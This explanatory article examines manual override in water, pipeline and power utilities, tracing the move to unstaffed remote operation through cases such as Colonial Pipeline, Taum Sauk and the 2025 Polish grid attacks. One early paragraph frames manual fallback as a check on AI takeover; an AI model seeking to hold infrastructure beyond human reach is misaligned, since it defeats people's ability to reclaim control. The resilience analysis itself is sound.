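# Manual override in utilities: is it shrinking as remote operation spreads?

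## What manual override means in a utility

Manual override in a utility is the ability of people to take control of a process, such as pumping water or switching a power line, from the remote and automatic systems that normally run it. The equipment, people and know-how that make this possible are the utility's manual fallback. Power companies, waterworks and pipeline operators once relied almost entirely on staff who worked beside the machines, read the gauges and turned the valves. Over several decades they moved most of that work to distant control rooms and to small computers at the sites, and many sites now normally have no operator present.

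Computers replaced the old hand controls in some places and were added alongside them in others. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards agency, covers OT, the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. It traces much of today's OT to engineers adding computing to existing physical systems, "often replacing or supplementing physical control mechanisms". A handwheel is still there if the computer supplemented it, but a crew that drives out to a site where the computer replaced it may find nothing to turn.

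Utilities need manual override for ordinary problems such as storms, software faults and intruders. It also comes up in arguments about AI takeover, a scenario in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot reverse. The reasoning is that equipment people can run without computers would limit what such systems could keep under their control.

### From the control room to the pump

*New Control System and HMI Screens for a Municipal Ground Water Well* (Nasby, 2020) describes a 60-horsepower well pump in Guelph, Ontario, that lifts about 35 litres of water a second. To stop such a pump, an operator uses a human-machine interface (HMI), a set of screens showing the state of pumps, valves and tanks. The HMI is part of the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, through which operators in a control room monitor and run distant equipment. When the operator selects "stop", a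 control server sends the instruction to the site over a cable, telephone or radio link.

At the site, the instruction reaches a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that repeatedly reads its instruments, runs a stored program and sets its outputs accordingly. The PLC changes one output, the motor starter cuts the current, and the pump stops. The pump's motor is an actuator, the engineering term for a part that acts on the physical process. NIST also gives valves, breakers and switches as examples. The reading from the flow meter, a sensor, then drops to zero. The PLC sends that reading back when the control server next polls the site, which may be five seconds or a minute later, and the operator's screen updates.

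An operator in the control room can't see the pump and relies on a reported reading. If that reading is missing or wrong, nobody there can tell whether the pump has stopped.

Much of the control also happens at the station, without the control room. The PLC at the Guelph well adjusts the chlorine dose to the flow of water and shuts the station down if the chlorine level goes too high or too low. A station that loses its link to the control room can therefore often keep running under its own program. Losing the link is much less serious than a fault in the PLC, and the two require different work from whoever drives out to deal with them.

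### Where a person or a device can step in

An operator in the control room can take a pump off its automatic schedule and command it directly. People in the industry may well call this manual operation, and a human does make the decision, but it is not part of the manual fallback. It depends on every link from the screen to the PLC, so it doesn't help when the SCADA system is down or when the operators have stopped trusting it.

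The fallback is mainly local control, meaning operation by a person at the site. It usually relies on a selector switch on a panel, and the trade magazine Efficient Plant distinguishes two types. A local-off-remote switch determines where commands come from, while a manual-off-auto switch determines whether an operator adjusts the output or it follows some condition in the process. Both settings matter to someone arriving at a malfunctioning station.

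A person at the site may still depend on the software. Seattle Public Utilities' *Chapter 10 I&C (SCADA)* (2021), the design standard for that city's water and drainage controls, includes terms for hand-off-auto and local-off-remote switches, and for graphical operator screens mounted on panels in the field. Someone who presses a button on such a screen relies on a computer to stop the pump, even when standing next to it. A hand-operated valve or a physical breaker switch moves the actuator without the digital system. NIST groups these hand controls with old-fashioned gauges, thermometers and audible alarms, which makes sense because a person operating a valve by hand needs a reading that did not come through the suspect system.

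Some stops are hardwired, meaning they are connected by a dedicated circuit and work without software or a network. An emergency stop button that breaks the motor's own circuit will stop the pump whatever the PLC's program is doing. Hazardous plants may add a safety instrumented system, a separate control system used only to bring the process to a safe state, although many of these are now digital.

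Passive limits work without a network or a person. A relief valve opens when pressure passes a set value, and a rupture disc bursts. These devices limit damage but don't keep the service running. A buffer, which is a stored supply of water, fuel or energy, can do that temporarily. For example, a water tower keeps supplying a town while the pumps are stopped, which gives someone time to reach the site and make repairs.

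### Stopping, holding and running

NIST advises designing OT so that it can step down from full automation to an emergency mode in which operators do more, and then to "manual operation" with no automation. Manual operation covers tasks of very different difficulty: stopping the process, holding it in a safe state once it has stopped, and, hardest of all, running it by hand or restarting it by hand after a failure.

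Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast, faced each of these jobs in May 2021, after criminals got into its office computers and demanded a ransom. According to the written testimony of Blount, Colonial's chief executive, employees began the shutdown at about 5:55 in the morning and had confirmed by 6:10 that all 5,500 miles of pipeline were down. A month later investigators had still found no sign of the intruders in the OT, so employees probably stopped the pipeline with the normal remote controls. Stopping every station by hand would have taken longer, but only because employees would have had to drive to the stations.

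Colonial needed people in the field to keep the pipeline safe. Blount told a U.S. congressional hearing in June 2021 that the company kept the pipeline under pressure so it could restart faster, and that staff went out to read the gauges, "the old-school way of watching pipeline pressures". Crews also drove more than 29,000 miles along the route because, in the first hours, the company did not know whether someone had attacked the pipe as well.

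Senator Josh Hawley asked whether Colonial could operate the pipeline manually. Blount, its chief executive, answered that it had done so on small portions to ease the fuel shortage. The operations team had considered running the whole system that way but concluded that repairing the damaged IT would be quicker. He added that many of the people who once ran the line by hand "are retiring or they are gone". Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown* (2021) reports that service resumed on May 12, five days after the shutdown. This is one company's experience, described by a chief executive who had a decision to defend, but his admission about manual operation is easier to believe because it didn't help his case.

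Stopping a process takes one change, to a state that everyone knows in advance, whereas running it manually means closing the control loop by hand, repeatedly reading the instrument, judging the correction and moving the valve. Automatic loops do this at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes, and NIST notes that people may be unable to meet such timing reliably. The person at one station also has to coordinate with the others, since a change at one pump alters the pressure further down the pipe.

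The number of people needed also climbs quickly. Guelph's SCADA system links 35 facilities, and Nasby reports that the city staffs it on weekdays from eight to four, with an operator on call after hours. Keeping one person at a post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four people on 40-hour weeks, so 35 posts would take about 147 people. That is an upper bound, because a well that runs steadily may need only a visit each shift. Even a tenth of that number would be about 15 people, compared with one on call.

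Stopping is not always the safe choice either. Sewage keeps flowing in after a pump is stopped. On a power grid, stopping the supply is itself the harm everyone is trying to avoid, and the fallback is worth little there unless people can use it to run or restore the service.

### Four senses of shrinking

A claim that the manual fallback is shrinking could mean any of these:

- Utilities remove the hand controls. A refit takes out the handwheel, the gauge or the panel switch, or leaves a switch that only passes a request to the PLC.
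- Utilities remove the staff. The controls are still there, but somebody has to travel to them.
- The skill goes. People can reach the site and the controls work, but nobody present has ever run the process that way.
- There is less time to respond. The buffer gets smaller, or the process gets faster, until a person cannot arrive and act before the harm is done.

The last of these is easy to miss because nothing visible has to change. If a tank holds 2,000 cubic metres of water and supplies a district using 100 cubic metres an hour, the operators have 20 hours when the pumps stop. If the district grows until it uses twice as much, they have ten, even though the tank, valves and crew are unchanged. The buffer has to outlast the time it takes to notice the problem, reach the site and do the work. NIST also warns that non-digital controls may require operators to travel to a remote site, and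 that people may respond more slowly than automation would.

A site can lose its staff and still keep full local control. The Wisconsin Administrative Code lets a water treatment plant run unattended under conditions that include manual override of all the plant's operations and functions, a daily visit by an operator, and standby operators for the hours when nobody is there. A count of empty control rooms would record such a plant as a loss, even though its hand controls had not changed.

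Other states ask for much the same. Connecticut's guidance calls for electrical controls that allow both manual and automatic operation of all pumps and motors. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Policy Statement on Automated/Unattended Operation of Surface Water Treatment Plants*, in its 2012 text, calls for a standby operator within a reasonable response time of the plant and enough treated water in storage to cover a shutdown. It also requires the plant to shut down automatically on any major alarm and forbids automatic restart, so a person must do the harder job of restarting it. The statement is part of a shared set of design standards, and the department's *10 States Standards* lists a 2022 edition as current. These rules establish what a plant must have, but not whether the switches still work or whether the standby operator has ever used them.

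### Could the power industry still do it?

People in the power industry disagreed about this a decade ago. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity in western Ukraine, and crews there restored it by hand within six hours. This led American utilities to wonder whether they could do the same. Behr and Sobczak (2016), in *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense*, quoted Tom Fanning, then chief executive of the large US utility Southern Company. "The electric power industry could be run manually," he said. "We used to do it."

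Marty Edwards, who directed the US government's emergency response team for industrial control systems, was more guarded in the same E&E News article. He said some manual control is easier to keep when a utility has people to deploy in one small region, and harder when its sites are scattered across several states. Fanning was right that the industry had once run by hand, so manual operation was physically possible, at least on the grid of that time. Edwards was raising a separate question, whether utilities now have people close enough to their sites to do it.

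Joe Weiss, a specialist in control-system security, expressed the doubt more harshly on Control Global that year. He quoted Ray Parks, a former assessor at Sandia National Laboratories, who said that every power plant and refinery he had visited claimed to have a manual backup plan. The plans proved inadequate when Parks asked who would be at each location or when anyone had last tested them. This is Parks's recollection, and Weiss says it matches his own experience, but neither man gives a count. Weiss also mentions an unnamed US utility that lost its SCADA system to a cyberattack and took about four months to recover. The utility ran by hand in the meantime, but it had to put people back in its substations to do so.

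## Substations: local control and the move to unstaffed sites

Weiss's unnamed utility normally ran its substations remotely. Many power companies now do the same, and some have for most of a century.

A substation is a yard or building where power lines meet. Its transformers change the voltage, usually from the high levels for long-distance lines to the lower levels for a town, and its switches connect or disconnect lines. To disconnect a live line, operators first open a circuit breaker, which interrupts the current. They then open a disconnect switch, which generally can't break a heavy current safely but leaves a visible gap in the conductor, so workers can see that the line is disconnected before they touch it.

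### Opening a line remotely and by hand

Suppose a power line must be disconnected at the substation so that a crew can repair it. The system operator, the person in the control room responsible for that part of the network, decides when to disconnect it. To do this remotely, the operator selects the breaker on a screen and commands it to open. SCADA carries the command to the substation, where a controller energises a coil in the breaker. The breaker's mechanism pulls its contacts apart, and the new position appears on the operator's screen. If the disconnect switch has a motor, the operator then opens it the same way. Interlocks, wiring or logic that blocks an unsafe sequence, should prevent anyone from opening the disconnect switch before the breaker.

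Remote operation works only while the local/remote selector at the substation is set to remote. On local, the equipment doesn't respond to commands from the control room, but the setting doesn't change who may order the switching. The *Switching and Clearance Manual* (2024) of Snohomish PUD, a public utility in Washington State, gives the system operator authority over switching on the utility's lines, stations and equipment. Under the utility's *Clearance Procedures for District Employees*, an employee standing next to a switch still needs an order to operate it, with exceptions such as equipment at 600 volts and below.

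To operate a switch by hand, a crew drives to the substation and contacts the control room. Both sides identify themselves, and the operator gives the order directly to the employee who will work the switch. Snohomish PUD's *Communications* prescribes three spoken exchanges, in which the employee repeats the order before acting on it. A similar state law, Washington State Legislature's *WAC 296-45-335*, requires employees to repeat switching orders word for word.

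The employee then has to find the right switch among several that look alike. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine at another US utility, the Platte River Power Authority. The switchman carries the written program, checks the device's nameplate and location, rechecks the sequence, operates the device, and visually confirms that it has moved to the intended position.

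People make mistakes in switching too. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, examined utilities' switching forms and found that some had nowhere to tick off a completed step, and others put actions on several components in a single line. Some had no space for the name of the dispatcher or the person doing the switching.

Even where switching is remote, someone still has to visit the site when people are going to work on the equipment. Under Snohomish PUD's *Transmission Switching Procedures (115kV)*, an employee goes to the open switch, confirms that it is open, uncouples its motor, locks it and hangs a safety card on it. The operator then issues a clearance, the formal permission to work, and the crew tests the line and grounds it where applicable. The procedures also call for a visible gap at each clearance point. Acceptable points include manually operated switches and breakers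 that someone has withdrawn from their housing.

Ordinary maintenance therefore keeps bringing people to these devices, which gives a utility a reason to keep ones that can be worked by hand. Storms have the same effect. Under Snohomish PUD's *Operating Authority*, a line crew may patrol a circuit that has tripped and stayed off. The crew patrols the whole circuit, and the operator can re-energise it once everyone involved has reported in the clear. But these jobs exercise only part of the fallback, because a crew that isolates one line every week still gets little practice in running a substation without the control room.

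Washington's rule allows for a missing operator by having the employee in charge of the clearance take the operator's place "as necessary". That employee can see the switches in one yard. The system operator normally also knows what is happening at the other end of the line, which can't be seen from the yard.

### When the operators left

By 1915, engineers were working out how to run substations without attendants. In *Automatically controlled substations*, Allen and Taylor (1915) described how attendants started, loaded and shut down the machines in substations that fed electric railways between towns. They observed that the circuit changes the attendants watched for could operate relays directly. They also distinguished automatic substations from remotely controlled ones, a useful distinction because an automatic substation can lose its attendant without a remote operator taking over.

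Remote control followed soon after. The Municipal Information Network dates some of the earliest SCADA systems to the 1920s, when staff in a power plant's control room could monitor and operate a high-voltage substation next door. By 1931 the practice was well established in places. Stamper (1931), in *Automatic control of substations*, reported that the Columbia Gas and Electric Corporation had used automatic and semi-automatic stations for ten years. Ambuhl (1931), in *Automatic and supervisory control of substations*, wrote that Toronto's electric utility had a policy of equipping its moderate-sized distribution stations for automatic control or for supervisory control, as remote operation was then called. Toronto also had small unattended stations that signalled the dispatchers when a switch opened by itself.

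Los Angeles moved more slowly. According to Water and Power Associates' *Early Station Operations*, the city's power bureau staffed almost all of its distributing stations around the clock before the Second World War. Into the early 1950s, it employed more than 1,000 operators in substations and hydroelectric plants. They recorded readings from every transformer bank and feeder each hour and tested circuits after a breaker tripped. In many stations, they also turned on the streetlights on a schedule and phoned the dispatcher to report it. The utility began converting the staffed stations to remote control in the early 1950s and finished in the 1980s.

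Elsewhere, the motive was distance. The Lenkurt Demodulator (1968), a telecommunications newsletter, explained that growing power and gas networks had put substations and pumping stations in some of the remotest areas of the world, and that someone had to control them. A decade earlier, *Centralized supervision of a 65 kilovolt power network* (1958) had already described 20 unattended substations supplying coal mines and coking plants. Two control stations did all the switching, using about 10,000 telephone-type relays to supervise 1,300 items of equipment.

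In North America, unattended substations were an accepted design by about 1930, and at least one very large city had finished converting its attended distribution stations by the 1980s. An unstaffed American substation therefore probably reflects a change made before today's operators were hired rather than a current trend. In Europe, remote control of whole networks was clearly practical by the late 1950s, but it is less certain when it became normal. Neither the United States nor Canada appears to publish a national count of staffed substations, so the North American dates are based on individual companies.

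### Where staff are leaving now

The same change is recent in parts of Asia. India's largest transmission company, POWERGRID, opened a national control centre at Manesar, near Delhi, in April 2015. T&D India's *Over 90 per cent of PGCIL's substations remotely managed* counted 242 of the company's 259 substations under remote management in March 2021. By March 2025, POWERGRID was controlling 285 substations from its centres, out of a total that Power Line's *POWERGRID* (2025) put at 286. The total had risen to 291 a year later, according to POWERGRID's *Directors Report* (2026), which gives no new figure for remote control.

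These counts are of remotely controlled substations, which can still have people in them. POWERGRID's *National Transmission Asset Management Centre*, an undated planning document, does however set the aim of a "completely unmanned substation except security personnel". A maintenance hub would look after each group of three or four substations. The plan covered 192 substations in two phases, fewer than the company has since connected.

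If POWERGRID loses a control room, its main fallback is to use another one. It has a backup national centre in Bengaluru, about 1,700 kilometres from Manesar, and the national centre can take over from a regional one in an emergency. This protects well against a fire or flood at one site, but less well if operators no longer trust the remote system as a whole. The maintenance hubs would then have to supply staff for the substations.

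Remote operation of substations has spread unevenly in India. Power Peak Digest's *MPPTCL begins remote monitoring of substations* (2025) reports that the state transmission company in Madhya Pradesh had only just begun to run its older substations remotely. Staff at a larger substation nearby now control the first one, and the company planned to add three more.

Vietnam has gone further across a whole country. In VietnamPlus' *National Power Transmission Corporation launches first digital transformer station*, published before 2025, the state utility EVN said it had converted 670 of 844 substations (79 percent) to unmanned operation. EVN then set a 2025 deadline for moving its 220-kilovolt substations to remote operation, according to Lao Động's *Project to upgrade the control system to protect the Northern 220kV transformer*. In Hanoi, all 110- and 220-kilovolt substations run without on-site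 personnel, according to Hanoi Portal's *EVNHANOI pushes for dual transition*.

The Vietnamese case is also recent. In *Automation drives central Việt Nam's power sector transformation*, an official in Quảng Trị province told Việt Nam News that field staff did all the switching and fault checking by hand before 2016. The company therefore probably still employs people who did that work, whereas their counterparts in Los Angeles have retired.

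China is the largest case, and its unstaffed substations are the hardest to count. Hunan Daily (2026) describes a control station, set up in 2021, from which staff monitor the province's 500-kilovolt substations and can carry out routine inspections and switching with a mouse click. The newspaper calls this "unattended operation plus centralised monitoring" and reports that it is spreading quickly in the province. The article is promotional and gives no number of sites. In *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout*, Li puts the national total at roughly 100,000 substations but does not say how many have staff.

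*Algorithms for Object Detection in Substations* (2023) says manual inspection is the main method at Chinese substations above 500 kilovolts and accounts for more than half of the operating staff's workload. This describes practice and doesn't show that the law required anyone to be there. It isn't clear whether any country still requires operators to be stationed at its most important substations, and the published accounts of the Indian, Vietnamese and Chinese programmes don't mention such a rule.

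### Robots that look, and a few that touch

Unstaffed substations still have to be checked for faults such as oil leaks and overheating joints, and utilities increasingly use robots for this. The State Grid Corporation of China, the country's main grid company, planned to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026, according to Li's unnamed sources. Yang, reporting the same plan in the South China Morning Post, converts the 6.8 billion yuan budget to about US$1 billion. The largest group is 5,000 four-legged inspection robots. Some of these are for power lines and mountain terrain, but even if all of them went to substations, they would cover about one site in 20.

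Smaller programmes are under way elsewhere. POWERGRID and the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur have developed a robot that climbs stairs and looks for cracks, hotspots and leaks for up to two and a half hours on a charge. In Scotland, the grid company SSEN Transmission is about to start using an inspection robot at a converter station in Shetland, according to Shetland News' *Robot to 'roll out' at Kergord converter station for inspections* (2026).

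Inspection robots take over the attendant's visual checks but don't operate switches. Robots that operate equipment are much rarer. State Grid planned to buy 3,000 two-armed robots to handle equipment and respond to faults, and 500 humanoids to work on live lines. The published experiments are small. Liu and colleagues had a person in a virtual-reality headset steer a humanoid robot's arms towards one of two neighbouring wall switches, while software blocked movements that brought its tool too close to the wrong one. The robot operated the right switch in ten of twelve rounds and never operated the wrong one, but this was in a laboratory with no live high-voltage equipment around the switches. In a separate simulation with push buttons, the software raised safe completions from five out of nine to nine out of nine.

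Liu and colleagues argue that a humanoid robot could work in existing facilities with fewer alterations because the switch handles, cabinets, doors and stairs are designed for people. A utility that buys such robots has less need to replace its handles with motors, and people could still use the handles if the robots failed. But if only robots ever turn a handle, it is effectively another remotely controlled device, and the people who might have to turn it get no practice.

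### Why utilities prefer an empty yard

The first argument for remote operation is safety. Switching brings a worker close to equipment that is or may be live, and a fault there can produce an arc, an explosive electrical discharge through the air. Liu and colleagues cite US workplace-safety rules, under which only qualified people may work on energised equipment and employers should normally cut the power first. Protective clothing reduces the injury from an arc, but an operator in a distant control room isn't exposed to the arc at all.

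Speed is the other strong argument. An engineer at Quảng Trị's power company told Việt Nam News that staff could locate and handle a fault in about five minutes once the company had connected its equipment to SCADA. The official who recalled the years before 2016 said travelling and dealing with incidents used to take a great deal of time. In nearby Huế, operators can remotely disconnect the damaged section of a line and restore power to everyone else. For most customers in most outages, the remote system is much better than the crew it replaced.

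Companies also save on wages and travel, and need fewer skilled workers. In Đà Nẵng each team looks after five to seven substations. POWERGRID's planning document lists a lack of experienced manpower among the reasons for its control centres. An article in T&D World claims that utilities with condition-based monitoring routinely cut annual site visits by 40 to 50 percent. An engineer at a company that sells monitoring equipment wrote it, and the company paid to publish it, so the figure deserves some suspicion. A reduction is plausible, since a camera can do many of the checks that used to require a visit.

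None of these arguments requires a utility to remove the hand controls. Distance already protects the operator, and an unused handle doesn't slow a remote command. Local controls disappear because utilities are changing how the equipment inside a substation is connected.

### From wired panels to screens

In an older substation, a copper circuit connects a switch on the control panel to the breaker's coil. Turning the switch completes the circuit, and another circuit lights a lamp to show that the breaker has moved. This hardwired control needs only the station's battery.

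The drawback is the amount of wire. SEL, an American company that makes substation equipment, describes a 500-kilovolt substation in Ho Chi Minh City with 14 feeders, the circuits that run in and out of it. A station like this traditionally needs 280 kilometres of copper conductor and takes 12 workers 120 days to commission. SEL says modernising one with copper costs nearly $650,000. The company sells the alternative, but nobody disputes that the old method takes a lot of copper and labour. *Intelligent devices simplify remote SCADA installations in substations* explains that wiring also used to discourage utilities from adding remote control to old stations.

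A digital substation replaces many of those circuits with a network. Devices near the transformers and breakers convert measurements into data and send them over optical fibre, which carries many signals at once. Controllers elsewhere in the station read the data and send commands back the same way. A screen replaces the panel of switches and lamps, so a person using it depends on software, as with the operator screens on Seattle's field panels.

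How much of this a crew can bypass depends on where they are in the station. A disconnect switch commonly has a handle or crank, and even a motor-driven one may have a linkage that a person can uncouple, as Snohomish PUD's crews do. Circuit breakers usually store the energy for opening in a spring or compressed gas, and many have a mechanical release on their own cabinet. These parts survive digitisation fairly well because the network replaces the wiring, not the heavy machinery. The control panel in the building is the part most likely to be replaced by software. A crew that has lost the panel can probably still open a breaker, but they must do so at the breaker, close to the high voltage and without independent meters showing the state of the rest of the station.

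Anyone with the padlock key can work a manual handle, but a networked controller may require credentials. *Electric Power Utilities' Cybersecurity for Contingency operations*, written by Holstein, Cease and colleagues for CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, concludes that recovery teams need access to a substation's control devices and networks early in a disaster. Utilities therefore have to plan in advance how to grant that access and how to restore normal security before service resumes. Granting access is harder when crews come from several companies, because each company manages its own digital certificates. The working group also wanted crews to use only approved company computers, since a personal laptop could carry malware into the station. In its timeline for a wide-area disaster, teams are on site with communications and backup data three days after detection.

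The working group assumed a disaster such as a storm and left cyberattacks to others. In a storm, devices may be damaged or locked, but no one has tampered with their readings. If operators suspected tampering, valid credentials would get a crew into the controller but wouldn't give them any reason to trust its readings.

The spread of digital substations varies by country. SEL reports helping to modernise more than 30 in Vietnam. In the United States, the engineering firm Primera wrote in an undated article, *The Evolution of the Modern Substation*, that networked substations were still at an early stage. Interest has continued, with Latitude Media's *Rethinking the substation* (2026) announcing an October event on "software-defined" substations, but an event notice is little evidence of what utilities have installed.

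None of these countries seems to have a national count of substations that still have a working hardwired panel, or of breakers that a crew could operate with the network down. A utility could presumably make its own count by checking the drawings for each station and then sending someone to test the switches.

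## Power plants and dams run from a distance

A crew that reaches a circuit breaker can do the whole job by hand, because a breaker is either open or closed. Running a generator is harder. Someone or something has to keep it in step with the grid, which alternates 50 times a second in Europe and 60 in North America, and has to raise or lower its output as demand changes. How much of this a person can do beside the machine depends mostly on how the plant makes its electricity. Individual plants vary, but the usual arrangements are roughly these:

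| Plant | Who is normally there | What a person can stop by hand | What a person can run by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydropower | Often nobody at small plants, a crew at some large ones | The turbine, by shutting off its water | Often the turbine, and usually the floodgates, slowly |
| Gas peaking | A few people, or nobody between runs | The turbine, by cutting off its fuel | Very little without the digital controller |
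| Wind | Nobody, or technicians in working hours | Each turbine, or the whole site at its substation | Nothing useful |
| Solar and batteries | Usually nobody | Each inverter, or the whole site at its substation | Nothing useful |
| Large nuclear reactor | Licensed operators around the clock | The chain reaction, but not the heat left in the fuel | Some pumps and valves, but not the plant as a whole |

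### Hydropower and the water behind it

Hydropower is the easiest of these to run by hand. Water falls through a pipe and turns a turbine, and a ring of adjustable vanes controls the flow. A governor moves the vanes to keep the speed steady. On many older machines, an operator can take over from the governor, open the vanes slowly until the turbine reaches the right speed, connect the generator to the grid and then set its output. To stop the turbine, the operator closes the vanes. If they stick, a heavy gate further up can often drop under its own weight to cut off the water. Hydropower plants also need little electricity to start, which makes them useful for restarting the grid after a blackout, known as blackstart. Newer governors are digital, and their local panels may be screens rather than manual controls.

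A dam needs attention even when its turbines are off, because the river keeps flowing into the reservoir. Water that can't go through the turbines has to go over a spillway or through floodgates. Motors usually lift the gates, and many dams have a hand crank or a portable engine as a backup, but cranking up a large gate can take hours. The empty space left in the reservoir gives the crew some time, but the river may fill it before they finish.

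In August 2023, after days of heavy rain, a river rose and broke through part of Braskereidfoss, a hydropower dam in Norway. No attacker was involved. A grid failure had stopped the generators, and the automatic system that should then have opened the floodgates failed, according to West Hawaii Today's *Dam in Norway partially bursts after days of heavy rain* (2023). Police had considered blasting a hole in the dam but dropped the idea once the water broke through.

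Investigators also concluded that weaknesses a 1992 risk analysis had identified at the dam had not kept the gates shut that night, although fixing them might have limited the damage. The owner considered an operations centre staffed 24 hours a day its most important response to that analysis. Such a centre means that someone is always watching, but not that anyone is at the gate.

### Taum Sauk

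The upper reservoir at Taum Sauk, a pumped-storage plant in Missouri, failed in the opposite way, because the pumps kept filling it. The plant pumps water up to the mountaintop reservoir when electricity is cheap and releases it through turbines when electricity is expensive. Its owner, AmerenUE, ran the plant remotely, and nobody was at the upper reservoir when water began to spill over the wall before dawn on 14 December 2005.

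The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses most nonfederal hydropower dams in the US, investigated, and its staff published their findings in April 2006. The pressure gauges that measured the water level had come loose from their fixings and shifted, so they read several feet too low. The control system kept pumping, and the remote operator saw an ordinary-looking number on the screen.

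The plant had a second set of sensors to stop the pumps if the water got too high. But the wall had settled unevenly over the decades, and these sensors were set higher than its lowest stretches, so the water went over the wall before it reached them. The overflow washed away the rock bank underneath. More than a billion gallons ran down the mountain in about half an hour and destroyed the home of a state park superintendent, who survived along with his wife and three children.

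A person standing on the wall with a torch would have seen the problem, but remote operation was not the only cause. That September, staff at the site had seen water going over the wall on a windy day, and soon afterwards they found that the gauges had come loose. The company lowered the level at which the pumps were supposed to stop, left the repair for a later shutdown, and kept running the plant on readings that staff knew were doubtful.

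AmerenUE agreed to a $15 million settlement with FERC, set up a dam-safety programme and rebuilt the reservoir in concrete. The rebuilt reservoir returned to service in 2010 with a spillway, which the old one had lacked. If the gauges fail again, surplus water can drain safely without relying on a sensor or a person. The spillway does one job an attendant could have done, probably more reliably than someone working alone at five in the morning.

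### Four hours at a Norwegian dam

Hackers took control of working equipment at a dam in Bremanger, western Norway, on 7 April 2025 and opened a floodgate. Water ran out at 500 litres a second for four hours before anyone detected and stopped it, according to *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April*, a Reuters report carried by ArcticToday. The total was 7,200 cubic metres, a little under three Olympic swimming pools.

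The release hurt nobody. Water Power Magazine reports that the water was well below flood capacity and that the dam mainly serves fish farming, not electricity generation. Operators stopped the flow, but neither account explains whether they did it from a screen or at the gate. Closing one gate is quick by either method, so most of the four hours probably passed before anyone knew it was open. A hand control is no help during that time, but staff at the dam might have heard the water.

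### Gas peaking plants

A gas peaking plant runs only when demand is high, sometimes for a few hundred hours a year, so its owner has little reason to pay a crew to stay on site. Operators in a distant control room can start it within minutes. Technicians visit for maintenance and when the plant fails to start.

Someone at a gas-fired plant can easily stop the turbine with an emergency stop button or a valve on the gas pipe, but nobody can run it by hand. The turbine spins thousands of times a minute, and its controller adjusts the fuel many times a second to keep the flame alight without overheating the blades. A technician can start the turbine and set its output from a local panel, but the controller still adjusts the fuel. If the controller has failed, the technician has to repair it.

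### Wind, solar and batteries

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, but the grid uses alternating current. An inverter converts between them by switching transistors on and off thousands of times a second, with software timing each switch to match the grid. Most modern wind turbines pass some or all of their output through similar electronics. This switching has never had a manual control. As these plants replace older ones, the share of a country's electricity that people could produce under manual control falls, even if utilities remove no hand controls from the older plants that remain.

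A technician can easily stop a single unit by opening a switch at an inverter or pressing a button at the foot of a wind turbine, which turns the blades edge-on to the wind. The main breaker at the site's substation disconnects everything at once. Solar panels stay live while the sun is up, and a battery keeps its charge, so crews still have to treat a stopped solar or battery site as dangerous.

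Manual override takes longer when a company has many remote sites. Suppose it owns 30, and a crew needs an hour to drive to each one and another hour to make it safe. One crew would take 60 hours, or six ten-hour days. Six crews could finish in a day, if the company has that many and other owners with the same problem have not already hired them. One large thermal power station might produce as much power as all 30 sites combined, and its on-duty staff could stop it in minutes without leaving the building.

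The grid can do without any one small site. Small sites can also keep generating under their own controllers after losing contact with the control room, much as the Guelph well keeps pumping.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. CERT Polska, the national incident-response team, says in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* that the farms lost communication with the distribution companies, which run the local grids. The companies could no longer control the farms remotely, but the farms kept producing electricity.

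The damage was at the typically unstaffed substations that connect the farms to the grid. A crew sent to one could normally read the state of the site from a local screen, but that screen gets its data from the same unit that handles remote control, and the attackers had damaged those units. They had also destroyed data on some operator screens, according to an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, quoted by CyberScoop. A crew would therefore have had to rely on whatever gauges and switch positions it could see.

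Polish officials differed on how serious this was. Digital affairs minister Krzysztof Gawkowski said Poland had come "very close to a blackout", as quoted in The Record's *Poland says it repelled major cyberattack on power grid, blames Russia*. CERT Polska concluded that the attackers could have interrupted generation at the farms, but that losing all 30 would not have destabilised the national grid at that time. Its view is easier to accept because it analysed those sites in that day's conditions, though the analysis doesn't show what would happen if 300 sites went offline at once.

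CERT Polska did not publish how long the distribution companies went without remote control. Crews would have had to repair or replace equipment at each substation, presumably driving there through the snow. Because the farms kept generating, the crews did not have to do this within hours.

The same attackers also targeted two combined heat and power plants, which supply hot water for heating as well as electricity. At the larger plant, which heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, security software blocked the attack and the heat stayed on. The attack got through at the smaller plant, which supplies about 50,000 people. A steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's water stopped at about seven in the morning.

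Staff at the smaller plant began recovery work at about 7:30, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. They wrongly assumed that a contractor doing maintenance at the plant had made a mistake, but their repair was also right for the actual cause. They reset the affected controllers, reloaded the programs from backups and got the plant running again. CERT Polska describes the outage as short-term but doesn't give its exact length. No customers lost heat or electricity.

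The intruders remained in the plant's network until about 10:10, so for more than two and a half hours the operators were repairing a system that the intruders could still reach. The operators could not have known this. Resetting the controllers also erased records that investigators later wanted, but the need for heat in Poland in December seems to justify that loss.

The staff restored the turbine's software rather than running the turbine by hand. They could do this quickly because they were already in the building, knew the plant and had copies of the programs. A plant like this one loses much of its ability to recover quickly when its staff are removed, even if it has few hand controls left for them to use.

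### Four days in Britain

Much less is known about the British case. The Telegraph reported on 22 August 2026 that Iran-linked hackers had shut down a power plant for four days in July (SecurityWeek, *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days*). In a statement, the government confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" and denied any risk to the wider system (The Irish Times, *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant*, 2026). The following Monday, officials briefed the heads of energy companies on how to protect their equipment (Reuters, *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*).

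None of these accounts states the type of plant, whether anyone worked there, or what took four days. The Irish Times adds that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber agency, had apparently received no outage reports from regulated power station operators. Perhaps the generator was too small to fall under the reporting rules.

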